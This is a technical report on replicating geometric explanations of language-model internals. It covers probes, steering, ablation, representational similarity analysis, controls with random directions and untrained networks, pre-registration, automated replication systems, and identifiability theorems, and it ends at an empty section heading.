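# Mechanistic replication: testing whether the geometry of a language model's representations explains its behaviour

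## Internal geometry, behaviour and what a replication repeats

Mechanistic replication means checking an explanation of how a language model works by looking for the same internal structure, with the same function, in another training run or another model. This report covers geometric explanations. A language model computes long lists of numbers as it processes text, and researchers who treat each list as a point in space often find a pattern. For example, true statements may lie on one side and false ones on the other, or the points may form a circle or a grid. Many studies also conclude that the pattern explains something the model does, but a replication can confirm that the pattern exists without testing whether it explains the behaviour.

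### From text to points

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Most current models are transformers, stacks of layers that keep a running vector for each token. This running vector is the residual stream. It starts as a list of numbers standing for the token and its position. In each layer an attention step gathers information from earlier tokens, a feed-forward step works on the token's own vector, and both add their results to the stream. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes this as

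h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention(ℓ) + feed-forward(ℓ),

where h(ℓ) is the vector after layer ℓ. At the end the model converts the last vector into one score per token in its vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities. All the layers read from and write to the same stream, which is why, as *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) points out, it makes sense to study a direction in the stream as a whole.

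An activation is the list of numbers at one layer for one token, and it can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per number. *From Associations to Activations* (Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) studied eight open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and 28 to 42 layers, whose activations each contain between 3,072 and 5,120 numbers. The idea of representational geometry comes from neuroscience. *Neural tuning and representational geometry* (Kriegeskorte and Wei, 2021) defines the geometry of a set of stimuli as all the pairwise distances between their points. Work on language models uses the term more loosely, for angles, directions and shapes as well.

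### A model with three numbers

Suppose each of a model's activations had only three numbers, and a researcher recorded the activation at the full stop of each of four statements. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, recorded activations this way in Meta's LLaMA-2 models, using statements about cities. The numbers below are invented.

| Statement | Truth | Activation | Projection onto the truth direction |
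|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | true | (5, 2, 2) | 5.33 |
| Tokyo is in Japan | true | (3, 2, 4) | 5.33 |
| Paris is in Japan | false | (3, 1, 0) | 2.33 |
| Tokyo is in France | false | (1, 1, 2) | 2.33 |

A difference-of-means vector is the average activation on inputs with a property minus the average on inputs without it. Some studies subtract the average over all inputs instead. Activations average (4, 2, 3) on the true statements and (2, 1, 1) on the false ones, so the vector is v = (2, 1, 2). Dividing v by its length, √(4 + 1 + 4) = 3, gives the unit vector v̂ = (⅔, ⅓, ⅔), which has the same direction.

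A fifth statement, "Rome is in Canada", has activation x = (3, 1, 1). We project it onto the direction by multiplying matching coordinates and adding the products, which gives x · v̂ = 2 + ⅓ + ⅔ = 3. This is below 3.83, the midpoint between the two groups, so the readout is "false". This kind of readout is called a linear probe. Other probes find their direction by training a classifier rather than by subtracting averages. A trained probe may score well by memorising which words appear, so some researchers also train one on random labels to measure how much memorising alone achieves. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes this control.

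Principal component analysis (PCA) needs no labels. It subtracts the overall average, finds the direction along which the points vary most, then finds the next such direction at right angles to it, and so on. A PCA plot shows the points along the first two directions. Here the four points are the corners of a flat rectangle. The first component runs exactly along v and accounts for 53% of the variance, and the second separates Paris from Tokyo. The rectangle is 3 long in the truth direction and 2.83 in the city direction, so if the cities were slightly further apart, the first component would separate the cities instead. A PCA plot therefore depends on what else varies in the sentences, and Marks and Tegmark built their datasets to vary in little besides truth.

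The pairwise distances in the same rectangle are 3 between statements that share a city but differ in truth value, 2.83 between statements that share a truth value but differ in city, and 4.12 between statements that differ in both. Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013), in *Representational geometry*, call a table of such distances a representational dissimilarity matrix.

So far the researcher has only observed the activations. To steer the model, the researcher adds a multiple of the vector to the activation during the run, x′ = x + αv, and the remaining layers process the result. With α = 1, the activation for "Rome is in Canada" becomes (5, 2, 3), whose projection is 6, well within the range of the true statements. To ablate the direction, the researcher subtracts the part of the activation that lies along it. *From Directions to Cones* (2025) gives the usual formula, x′ = x − (x · v̂)v̂. For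 the same statement, this gives (3, 1, 1) − 3 × (⅔, ⅓, ⅔) = (1, 0, −1), whose projection is 0.

Ablation sets the coordinate along v̂ to 0 for all five statements, so the model can no longer use it to tell them apart. But 0 is lower than even the false statements, which are at 2.33, so the ablation may also push the model towards "false". Setting the coordinate to its average, 3.83, avoids this. Some papers use zero and others use the average, and a replication that switches from one to the other changes the experiment.

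Activation patching replaces a whole activation with one from another input instead of editing one direction. Marks and Tegmark ran a model on a prompt ending in the false statement that Chicago is in Canada, and on the same prompt with Toronto in place of Chicago. They copied activations from the Toronto run into the Chicago run, one token and one layer at a time, and recorded how far the answer moved from FALSE towards TRUE. Swapping activations affected the answer at the city's name, around the full stop, and at the end of the prompt, where the answer was already formed. They then searched for a truth direction in the activations around the full stop.

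Any strong enough intervention on a model's internals will change what it writes, so researchers repeat the intervention with a random direction or component of equal size, called a matched random control. In *From Behavior to Mechanism*, Jalal-Kamali (2026) ablated a direction that separates two ways Llama 3.3 70B responds to prompts. This cut the natural rate of the behaviour by more than half, while ablating a random direction of equal length had no effect.

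The control is weaker than it sounds. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) compares concept directions with ten random ones for each of 472 pairings of a concept and a model, and reports that removing the concept direction reduced the concept's separation 2,552 times as much as removing the median random direction did. In a space of d dimensions, a random direction has an expected squared overlap of only 1/d with any fixed direction, so when d is in the thousands, removing a random direction changes very little, as the paper notes. The ratio also doesn't show whether the model's output changed at all, because separation is a property of the activations.

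### Three claims in one sentence

"The geometry explains the behaviour" can mean several things. The *geometry claim* is that a model's activations have a stated shape or direction. The *use claim* is that the model's output depends on that structure. The *difference claim* is that differences in the structure between inputs, runs or models account for differences in behaviour.

Suppose the three-number model answers TRUE or FALSE and is right 95 times in 100. To produce each answer, a later attention step retrieves the country from the city's name and compares it with the one in the statement. No later component reads the coordinate along v, which is a by-product of earlier processing. The geometry claim is true, because measurements will show the rectangle. The use claim is false, because steering along v or ablating it changes none of the answers. Suppose the model is then trained five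 times. The gap between true and false statements is 3 in one run, 1 in another and 6 in a third, while accuracy varies between 93% and 96% with no relation to the gap. The difference claim is therefore false too. A replicator who measured only the gap would still count all five runs as successes.

The use claim can also hold without the difference claim. If later layers read v but need a gap of only 0.5 to answer reliably, ablating v ruins the answers in all five runs, even though the size of the gap does not predict behaviour.

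Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, found something close to the invented case in Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google. They started from a finding in behavioural economics that people gamble differently after a loss on paper than after a loss they have settled. From 756 matched pairs of prompts, they computed a difference-of-means vector between settled and open outcomes, which also separated the two kinds on new prompts. Steering along this vector, at five strengths and in both directions, did not change the median wager or the median risk rating. Wagers rose by 84 francs per standard deviation of projection onto the vector, but by only 5 francs after controlling for prompt content. Within matched pairs, the correlation between the change in projection and the change in behaviour was 0.072 for wagers and 0.001 for risk.

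This result directly shows only that adding this vector at this layer is a poor way to change Gemma's behaviour. I don't think it proves that Gemma ignores the distinction, because about a quarter of the 648 test prompts gave no usable comparison at each steering strength, and the same kind of steering barely affected the model even when the task was simply to label an outcome as settled or open.

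Where a researcher intervenes also affects the result. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained tiny two-layer models to close nested brackets in the right order. A probe could read the nesting depth from the residual stream, with a correlation of 0.67 on the harder versions of the task, yet ablating the depth direction did not reduce accuracy. Blocking the single attention link from a closing bracket to its partner cut accuracy on distant pairs by 0.967, compared with 0.014 for a random link. But further interventions showed that the same directions help to compute where that link points. An ablation only tests whether the model uses a structure after the point of intervention, so it can miss earlier use.

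Probes can also miss information that affects a model's answer. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that in image models that count objects, patching some middle-layer activations flipped the answer even though probes recovered little about the count from them.

### Five ways to repeat a study

| What the replicator does | What changes | Which claims it can test |
|---|---|---|
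| Reruns the same code | Nothing, by design | None afresh; it checks the reported numbers behind any of them |
| Repeats the analysis on new data | The prompts | Geometry and use in that one model; differences between inputs |
| Retrains with a new seed | The random choices in training | Geometry and use for the training recipe; differences between runs, given enough runs |
| Moves to another model | Usually design, size and training data together | Geometry and use across models; differences between models, though with many rival explanations |
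| Tests the idea by another method | The measuring tool | Geometry if the new method only reads activations; use if it intervenes |

The last column gives upper limits. A study that retrains a model and only measures its activations replicates at most a claim about geometry, regardless of how many seeds it uses.

In *MURANO*, Bayat Makou, Böge and colleagues (2026) did something close to a plain rerun of Marks and Tegmark's steering experiment, rebuilding it in new software on the same 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model. The score is the share of the gap between true and false statements that steering closes, where 0 means no effect and 1 means the model treats a false statement just like a true one, or the reverse. They got 0.88 and 0.98 for the two directions of steering, compared with 0.85 and 0.97 in the original.

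Their second reproduction succeeded only in part. An earlier study of GPT-2 small had identified three attention heads (the units that carry out the attention step) that supply the right name in sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Bayat Makou and colleagues found the same three heads at the top of the ranking, but they did not confirm that the model needs them. Replacing the outputs of all three with their averages moved the model's preference for the right name from 3.484 to 3.520, a slight increase where a drop would be expected if the heads were necessary. They did not call their third experiment a reproduction; it borrowed an idea from earlier work but used a different model, concept and intervention.

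Repeating an experiment on new data tests whether a direction reflects the property or the particular prompts. Jalal-Kamali repeated the ablation on a complementary set of items and got a stronger effect. The direction ablated this time had a cosine similarity of 0.82 with the first (1 means identical, 0 means perpendicular).

A seed is the number that fixes the random choices in training, so two runs that differ only in seed are independent trainings of one recipe. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, describes a model by its architecture, initial parameters and training data, and treats a new seed as the smallest change from the original. Even this change can make it unclear what counts as the same mechanism. Trott tracked attention heads that attend to the previous token through nine seeds of each of four sizes of Pythia,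 a family of open research models. The heads appeared at about the same point in nearly every run, after about 2 billion tokens, but their positions varied more. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) reports a similar result in the smallest Pythia, where performance developed similarly across seeds but the key heads were in different layers. Whether such a result counts as a successful replication depends on whether the replicator expected the same layer or only the same function. Pre-registration settles this in advance by fixing predictions, measures and decision rules in writing before the replicator sees the data.

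The method used to find a direction can change the conclusion about whether the model uses it. Marks and Tegmark also found truth directions by logistic regression, a standard way to train a probe, and these classified statements about as accurately as difference-of-means vectors did. But in the 13-billion-parameter model, with both directions taken from the same statements about cities, steering with the logistic direction covered only 0.13 of the gap from false to true, compared with 0.77 for the difference-of-means vector. Someone who had repeated the study with logistic regression alone would have concluded that the model makes little use of its truth direction.

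Successful steering also does not establish what a direction represents. A vector built by contrasting likely and unlikely text, with no statements of fact in it, closed 0.70 of the same gap. This may be because truth and likelihood are strongly correlated (0.95) in the statements Marks and Tegmark used for that test.

### Comparing models whose coordinates do not match

A new seed or a new model brings a practical difficulty. The third number in one model's activation has no counterpart in another's, and the lists may differ in length, so nobody can subtract one activation from the other. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) avoids the problem by comparing tables of distances. Khaous and Wisniewski (2026), in *A Better Metric Will Not Save You*, set out the standard form, which in simplified notation reads

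RSA(X, Y) = ρ(D(X), D(Y)).

X and Y are the activations of two models for the same N items. D lists the N(N − 1)/2 distances between pairs of items within one model. Spearman's correlation, ρ, compares the rank order of two lists, so their scale doesn't matter.

A second invented model has only two numbers per activation, and the four statements form a rectangle 6 long in the truth direction and 4 in the city direction. The six distances are in the same order as before, so RSA is 1. If we swap the sides, so that cities lie 6 apart and truth values 4, RSA drops to 0.5, although a truth probe can still separate true from false perfectly with a straight line.

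The score stays the same under any change that preserves the distances. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, list the relevant cases: reordering the coordinates, rotating or reflecting all the points together, and shifting them all by the same vector change no distance, while uniform scaling multiplies every distance by the same factor. A general linear map can distort both distances and angles.

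An RSA score means little without a baseline. Khaous and Wisniewski compared speech models with the measured acoustics of vowels in fifteen languages. Trained models scored 0.90, simple sound features that involve no learning scored 0.85, and untrained networks with random weights scored 0.50. The gap between trained models and simple features was 0.0545, but it changed by 0.146 on average when different vowels were compared, even with the number of vowels held fixed. Researchers replicating a result in language models must likewise choose words or prompts, and two teams may disagree only because they chose different ones.

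Agreement between models also depends on which distances one compares. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) compares ten independently trained models of several designs and reports a mean rank agreement of 0.62 for activations in the middle layers and 0.88 for a geometry derived from the models' predictions.

RSA cannot test a use claim. *The Geometry of Updates* (2026) proves that the score depends only on the distances among the activations, so what later layers do with those activations doesn't affect it. The invented model whose later layers ignore v would score a perfect 1 against a model with identical activations whose later layers rely on v.

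## How these replications are designed and when they count as successes

A replicator has to decide what to hold fixed, what to change, which controls to run, which result would count as a failure, and what counts as one replication. Some of these choices can change the result by more than the size of the effect being studied.

### What stays fixed and what changes

In *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, Hollowell (2026) tried to change only the model. Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) had computed directions for 171 emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found that they form a pattern resembling human ratings of emotion. Hollowell looked for the same pattern in Google's Gemma 2 27B, using the same emotion words, the same prompt for generating stories, a layer at the same relative depth and the same way of averaging over tokens. The original stories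 were not public, so Hollowell had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 205,200 new ones to the same design. If Gemma had written its own stories, a difference in the results could have come from the stories or from how the two models represent them.

Even this careful swap changes the developer, the model family and the training at once. This version of Gemma has only learned to predict text, while Claude has also been trained as an assistant. A pattern that appears in both models holds despite all three differences, but if it appears in only one, the comparison can't show which difference is responsible.

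Holding a procedure fixed is also hard when the original leaves out steps. Singh (2026), in *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, reproduced LeWorldModel, which learns to predict what happens when an agent moves around a simple two-room arena. A planner uses the predictions to reach goals, and the model is not a language model. Whether training worked at all depended on four processing steps, which Singh found in the code but not in the released configuration files.

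The test described in the original paper also differs from the one in its code. Singh ran the original trained weights through both. The model reached 84% of goals under the version in the code, close to the published 87%, but only 14% under the version in the paper's appendix. On fifty identical episodes, choosing the goals differently cut success from 84% to 8%, even though the planner had three times as many steps. A replicator who had used only the appendix would have reported a failed replication of a model that performs about as published. Replicators can guard against this by first running the original weights through the new test whenever those weights are public.

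### Deciding in advance what failure looks like

Hollowell listed outcomes that would count as failure, such as correlations with human ratings no better than chance, but set no numerical thresholds. That leaves middling results to the author's judgement.

Setting a numerical threshold in advance makes it harder to count a weak result as a success. Jiang and Zhang (2026), in *A Circuit, Not The Circuit*, studied Mamba, a family of language models that carry a compressed summary of the text forward instead of attending back to earlier tokens. They predicted that at least three of four existing measures would pick out largely the same components as their own measure, with an overlap above 0.4 (0 means no shared components, 1 means identical sets). The overlap was between 0.07 and 0.15, compared with about 0.05 by chance, so the prediction failed. Without the threshold, they could have described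 this result as agreement above chance.

In *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer*, Shan (2026) fixed nearly everything about the study in advance. The study tests whether Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model, represents the operations "next", "previous" and "mirror image" in a form that carries over from one set of symbols to another. It uses three sets of sixteen symbols: the integers 0 to 15, the letters a to p, and the four-digit binary strings.

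In one case the source is the integer 3 and the recipient is the letter i. Shan takes the model's activation when the prompt asks for the integer before 3, subtracts the activation when it asks for the integer after 3, and adds the difference while the model works out the letter after i:

h′ = h(i, next) + [h(3, previous) − h(3, next)].

Without the intervention, the right answer is j. If the difference encodes the operation itself, the model's answer should shift towards h, the letter before i. Shan computes a separate difference for each of the sixteen symbols instead of one average vector.

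Two prompt wordings, three pairs of symbol sets and six ordered pairs of operations give 36 candidates. Shan fixed this list, the controls and the rules for passing, then chose the layers on a first set of data before opening a second. Five candidates passed on the first set and three on the second, but only the example above passed on both. Its p-value on the second set was 0.0069 after Holm's correction, which sets a stricter standard because some of 36 tests would look significant by chance.

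Of the four candidates that passed only the first time, two never had a second causal test because the model did not answer the ordinary questions accurately enough, and the other two failed it. One of the failures was the same operation in reverse, from previous to next, with a p-value of 0.003 before correction and 0.097 after. Both failures would have met the usual 0.05 threshold without the correction, so the number of candidates that replicated depended on the decision, made in advance, to correct the p-values.

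Shan kept the frozen plan in a private record, which gives outsiders less assurance than a public registry would. Shan also repeated the surviving test with different intervention software and got the same twelve estimates. This is good evidence that the code is correct but adds little evidence about the model, since the weights and inputs were the same.

### Controls inside the trained model

In Shan's surviving case, adding the difference closed 0.554 of the gap between the two answers, while 32 matched random controls closed 0.034 on average. By that comparison, almost all of the effect depends on the direction.

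Shan also ran a harder control, adding the difference for a wrong pair of operations, again at equal length. This closed 0.287 of the gap, so about half of the effect does not depend on having the right operation. A researcher who used only random directions as controls would have attributed the whole effect to the operation.

Jiang and Zhang had the same problem with a random control when they removed components from Mamba models. They tested whether the models could retrieve a fact hidden in a long text. The largest model of each generation, Mamba-1 2.8B and Mamba-2 2.7B, succeeded in all 30 trials. Both failed every trial without the components that respond selectively to the beginning of a text, while removing the same number of random components did no harm. Jiang and Zhang then removed the same number of the most active components outside the selected set. Mamba-2 still retrieved the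 fact, but Mamba-1 failed every time, so the random control had made the selected components look more special in Mamba-1 than they were.

### Controls on untrained networks

None of these controls can reveal a fault in the method of analysis itself. To check for one, researchers can run the whole analysis on a system that cannot contain the structure they are looking for. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found places in its brain whose activity seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs. They had tested so many places that some matched by chance.

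Méloux and colleagues apply the idea to AI in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025). If a method also finds a convincing explanation in a network with random weights, which has learned nothing, then finding one in a trained network is poor evidence that the network learned what the explanation describes. This matters especially for replication, because an artefact of the method can appear in every model tested, and the repeated successes then look like strong support.

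They turn the idea into a test. Run the method on B randomised networks and count the number, k, that score at least as well as the trained one. The p-value is

p = (1 + k) / (B + 1).

With 20 randomised networks the smallest possible value is 1/21, or 0.048, so even a small number can reach the usual threshold.

Méloux and colleagues tried this on BERT, an older language model from Google, with probes that classify film reviews as positive or negative. The probes beat guessing in every layer, but the test couldn't distinguish them in any layer from probes trained on 100 randomly initialised copies of BERT. For parts of speech, such as noun and verb, the probes beat those trained on the random copies only in the middle layers. The other layers may still contain the information, because much of it is already present in the vectors that stand for individual words and survives a pass through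 random layers.

A third experiment used place names in a small Pythia model. The randomised versions kept the trained word vectors and had random weights only in the layers above them. A probe on the word vectors alone explained about 45% of the variance in latitude and longitude. This fell to about 38% after the random layers. It stayed somewhat higher in the trained layers, and the difference was clear by the final layers. So the model does build on the map, but most of the map is already in the word vectors. Without this control, a study that found the same map in ten models might only be comparing their word vectors.

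The right control depends on the claim. A fully random network tests whether training matters, and random layers above trained word vectors test whether the trained layers add anything to the word vectors. When the evidence comes from a probe, neither control tests whether the model uses the information the probe decodes, since trained layers could make that information easier to decode even if it never affects the model's output.

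### What counts as one replication

Suppose a team measures the effect of steering in three models, with 1,000 different prompts in each. The effect varies between models with a standard deviation of 0.2, and between prompts within a model with a standard deviation of 0.5. The standard error of the overall average is

√(0.2²/3 + 0.5²/3,000) = √(0.01333 + 0.00008) ≈ 0.116.

If the team treats all 3,000 prompts as independent, it gets

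√((0.2² + 0.5²)/3,000) ≈ 0.010,

which is about twelve times too small for a claim about models in general.

If the average effect is 0.15, it would look beyond doubt with the smaller standard error, at 15 standard errors above zero, but it is only 1.3 above zero with the larger one. Because there are only three models, the 95% confidence interval using the larger standard error runs from about −0.35 to 0.65. Ten times as many prompts would still leave the standard error at 0.116, while spreading the original 3,000 prompts over 30 models would cut it to 0.038.

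A small standard error is legitimate if the claim concerns only these three models. The differences between them are then part of the result, and the standard error is 0.5/√3,000, or about 0.009. Using this standard error to support a claim about language models in general is a mistake.

Singh's study of the two-room arena was careful but still ran into this problem. Critics of such models had argued that the planner should do worse when the goal is in the other room, because it has to move away from the goal before approaching it. Singh matched 110 pairs of goals at almost identical distances, with one goal of each pair in the planner's room and one in the other room. The design had an 82% chance of detecting a 20-point difference, and Singh fixed the decision rules and the full list of 220 episodes before running any of them.

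| What Singh tested | Same room | Other room | Difference | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First checkpoint, as registered | 79.1% | 40.0% | +39.1 points | 3.4 × 10⁻⁸ |
| First checkpoint, corrected scale for actions | 74.5% | 61.8% | +12.7 points | 0.054 |
| Another checkpoint | 14.5% | 20.9% | −6.4 points | 0.248 |

Most of the effect disappeared when Singh corrected how the planner's actions reached the same checkpoint (a saved set of a model's weights), and it did not appear at all in the other checkpoint. The 110 pairs had produced a precise result for only one checkpoint under one set-up. Pre-registration stopped Singh from choosing the analysis after seeing the data, but it could not show that the result would hold elsewhere.

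The last row is weaker evidence than it looks. The second checkpoint reached only 17.7% of goals overall, compared with 59.5% in the registered test, and a difference between rooms is hard to detect when the planner fails at most goals. The two checkpoints also differ in several training settings. Singh concludes that the effect is not an established property of the method, but does not claim that it is absent.

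### When several mechanisms pass the same test

An ablation can succeed without identifying the whole mechanism. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example. The input X is 0 or 1, two components A and B each copy it, and the output is 1 if either copy is 1. Setting B to 0 leaves the output correct, which suggests that A is the whole mechanism, but setting A to 0 instead suggests the same of B. Forcing A to 1 when X is 0 changes the output to 1, which shows that B is not the whole mechanism.

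Jiang and Zhang found overlapping mechanisms in Mamba-2. Each of the model's components, called heads, has a gate that controls how strongly a token writes to the running summary. Many gates open wide at line breaks and at the marker that begins a text. In the 2.7-billion-parameter model, they chose one set of about 250 heads by selective response to the beginning marker and another of about 250 by overall strength of activation. The two sets have only 13 heads in common.

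Both sets pass the ablation test. Removing the first set raised the model's error on the opening tokens of a text by 1.70 nats more than removing random heads did, and removing the second raised it by 2.40. (Each added nat divides the probability that the model gives the correct token by about 2.7, on a geometric average.) The 13 heads that the sets share do not explain the whole effect. When the model had to predict line breaks, removing only the unshared heads raised the error by 6.58 nats for the first set and 1.68 for the second. On the opening tokens, only the first set's unshared heads mattered, while in a smaller Mamba-2 model only the second set's did.

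This comparison came after the pre-registered part of the study, so it should itself be replicated. If the result holds, there are two possible explanations when a study retrains a model and finds the mechanism in different heads. The mechanism may have moved, or both runs may contain both sets of heads and the search may have found a different set each time. Jiang and Zhang suggest searching the same model with a second method and then ablating the heads on which the two searches disagree, which took them two extra runs.

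### Four ways to declare success

Researchers call a replication successful when the effect is statistically significant, when it is similar in size to the original effect, when the qualitative pattern is the same, or when the effect is large enough to change what the model writes. A result can meet some of these standards but not others.

*Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) repeats an experiment that Lindsey and colleagues (2025) ran on Claude 3.5 Haiku. In the original, replacing the model's internal features for one rhyme word with those for another changed how it ended a line of verse, but only when the researchers intervened at one particular token. Jacopin tried this in seven setups, each combining a small open model, a tool for splitting its activations into features, and a rhyme. Two of the seven show how much the standards for success can differ.

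| Standard | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen3 0.6B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the new rhyme word | rises from 0.00000005 to 0.48 | rises from 0.00000003 to 0.0000045 |
| Same pattern: only one token works | met | met |
| Significant | met, across all seven together | met, across all seven together |
| Similar in size to the original | hard to say | not met |
| Changes the text (probability of at least 0.1) | met | not met |

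In Qwen, the word's probability rises 157-fold, but only to about 1 in 220,000. The effective token is one of the last two in the prompt in all seven combinations, though only two of them change the generated text. Jacopin puts the chance of all seven tokens falling there at 3.3 × 10⁻⁸ if every position were equally likely.

The position of the largest effect is a weak standard for replication here. In Gemma, all ten random features used as controls also had their largest effect at the final token, where an intervention has the most direct route to the output. The real feature differed in the size of its effect. It raised its word to a probability of 0.48, while the best random feature raised its own word to only 0.0000036. The Gemma result also occurred at a different token from the original, just before the rhyme word instead of at the preceding line break, so the two results may not involve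 the same planning.

"Similar in size" is hard to judge because the studies measured different things. In the original, the new word ended the line in 70% of cases in a test on 25 poems, whereas Jacopin's 0.48 is the probability of the next token after one prompt. Similar size also may not be enough for a result to count as replicated. Hollowell found almost the same correlation with human ratings of arousal as the original study (0.67 against 0.66), but did not count it as replicated because it was not stable across layers and sets of emotions.

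Judging success by statistical significance also has problems, because two ordinary rules can lead to opposite conclusions about the same result. In Singh's second test, the 95% interval for the difference ran from +0.5 to +24.9 points, which excludes zero, but the exact test gave p = 0.054, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05.

The standard for a successful replication should depend on the claim being tested. If the claim is that a geometric pattern exists, it is reasonable to test whether the pattern is stable and stronger than in an untrained network, even if it has no effect on the model's text. If the claim is that the model uses the pattern, the output must change by more than it does under strict controls, and the replication should report the absolute change alongside any ratio. If the claim is about a difference between inputs, runs or models, the uncertainty should reflect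 how many of them are being compared.

### Automated replications

AI systems can now carry out much of this work, which could make it easy to test a claim in many models. In *Mechanist*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026) describe a system of the same name, built for research on how AI models work. They gave it the central claims of 16 recent papers, and it had to design and run its own experiments without access to the papers or their code. Two other systems, Claude Code and AI Scientist, received the same claims.

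Three human experts scored the results. Mechanist got 87.2% for its use of data, 83.3% for experimental design, 92.2% for execution and 86.5% for analysis. These scores are roughly 9 to 13 points above Claude Code's and 31 to 38 above AI Scientist's. Two language models acting as judges also ranked Mechanist first, by smaller margins. Mechanist scored much lower on safety papers, at 67.4%, but still above Claude Code's 48.2%.

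Some of Mechanist's advantage came from following the method required to test a claim. In one experiment, Mechanist used the required technique for finding a steering direction, while Claude Code substituted another. Mechanist also tuned the steering strength on separate data, while Claude Code used a fixed value. Either shortcut could cause an experiment to miss a real effect.

These percentages measure the quality of the work, not the share of claims that held up. The experts checked whether the data were properly separated, whether causal claims rested on actual interventions, and whether the conclusions matched the numbers. A system could earn full marks by agreeing with the original or by plausibly explaining a disagreement. A score of 87% is therefore possible whether most of the 16 claims are true or several are false.

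The systems had each claim before they started, so they also had the answer reached in the original paper. Benchmarks built from famous results have a related weakness. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) includes replication tasks such as finding the circuit that picks out the indirect object of a sentence, whose solution has been public since 2022. A system that learned the solution in training could reproduce it without being good at telling true claims from false ones. A better test would mix established claims with plausible false ones and count how often the system accepts each kind.

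## Theory: what two models that behave alike must share inside

Two models can give identical outputs for every input even though the distances and angles between their activations differ. So a replicator who finds a different geometry in a second model needs to know whether the difference affects the models' behaviour.

### Identical outputs, different angles

At the end of a language model, a matrix W turns the last activation h into scores, one for each token. Take any invertible matrix A, meaning one whose effect another matrix, A⁻¹, can undo. Replace every activation h with Ah, and replace W with WA⁻¹. The scores stay the same:

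(WA⁻¹)(Ah) = Wh.

Suppose two inputs have activations h₁ = (1, 0) and h₂ = (0, 1), and the row of W for some token is (2, 0). The token scores 2 for the first input and 0 for the second. Let A map h₁ to itself and h₂ to (1, 1). The token's row becomes (2, −2), and its scores are still 2 and 0. But the cosine similarity between the two activations rises from 0 to 0.71, and the distance between them falls from 1.41 to 1. If a third input has activation (0, 0), the rank order of the distances also changes, so RSA would show a difference between the two models even though their outputs are always the same.

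Steering carries over between the two versions, since adding a vector v in the original changes the scores by the same amount as adding Av in the altered version. An ablation can fail to replicate even though the two versions have exactly the same outputs, because its formula depends on angles. In the original, h₁ and h₂ are perpendicular, so removing the direction of h₁ from h₂ changes nothing. In the altered version, removing the direction of (1, 0) from (1, 1) leaves (0, 1), and the token's score drops from 0 to −2.

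Real transformers have less freedom than this because a normalisation layer rescales the activation before each attention or feed-forward step, and again before the final scores. Most current open models use RMSNorm, which divides the activation by its root-mean-square size and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned constant. A rotation does not change the activation's size, so the surrounding weight matrices can absorb it. The matrix A above keeps h₁ at length 1 but stretches h₂ to 1.41, so the layer would divide the two by different amounts. No single change to the later weights could undo that for every input.

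The learned constants still allow some change in geometry at the last layer. Rotating h₁ and h₂ by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), and doubling the second coordinate then raises their cosine from 0 to 0.6. A matching change to W keeps the scores the same.

Training also gives a reason to expect some versions more often than others, though it does not exclude the rest. Kornblith and colleagues argued that a measure of similarity should ignore rotations and reflections but not stretches, as Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) recount in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*. Gradient descent, the usual way of training a network, runs the same way in rotated coordinates but not in stretched ones, and the relative sizes of activations can matter to the task.

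### When equal outputs guarantee a linear match

If two models assign exactly the same probabilities, then under mild conditions their last activations can differ only by an invertible matrix. The proof is short. Write f(x) for the last activation on input x and g(y) for the row of W belonging to token y. Equal probabilities mean equal ratios between the probabilities of any two tokens, so for every token y and a fixed reference token y₀,

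f(x) · [g(y) − g(y₀)] = f′(x) · [g′(y) − g′(y₀)],

where the primes mark the second model. If activations contain M numbers, choose M tokens and stack their differences as the rows of two matrices, G and G′. Then G f(x) = G′ f′(x), and if G is invertible,

f(x) = G⁻¹G′ f′(x).

The matrix G⁻¹G′ does not depend on x, so one linear map converts every activation of the second model into the matching activation of the first.

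The main condition, called diversity, is that neither the activations nor the token differences are confined to a smaller subspace. Nielsen and colleagues consider this easy to satisfy in GPT-2 because it has about 50,000 tokens and far fewer dimensions. The two models must also share a vocabulary and have activations with the same number of dimensions, but their earlier layers can differ entirely.

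*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) drops both the diversity condition and the requirement of equal length. It separates the part of each activation that affects the scores from the rest. If two models have equal outputs, the parts that affect the scores are still related by a linear map, but the rest can be distorted in any way.

This determines which linear patterns the two models must share. Suppose a linear probe on a model's activation for a passage alone can recover the probabilities the model gives "yes" and "no" when the passage is followed by the question "Is the text written in English?" If this pattern lies in the part of the activation that affects the scores, either every model with the same outputs has it or none does. Finding it in a second such model would add no independent evidence, because the equal outputs already imply it.

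In some models, the difference between the vectors for "easy" and "easiest" is parallel to the difference between those for "lucky" and "luckiest". Marconato and colleagues prove that this is guaranteed to carry over to another model that behaves alike only within the part of the vectors that affects the scores. Within that part, the differences are parallel exactly when the log of the ratio between one pair's probabilities is a fixed multiple of the same log for the other pair, whatever text comes before.

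All of these theorems concern the last layer. Most studies look for truth directions, circles and grids in earlier layers, where Nielsen and colleagues describe the same question as open.

### Why nearly equal is not enough

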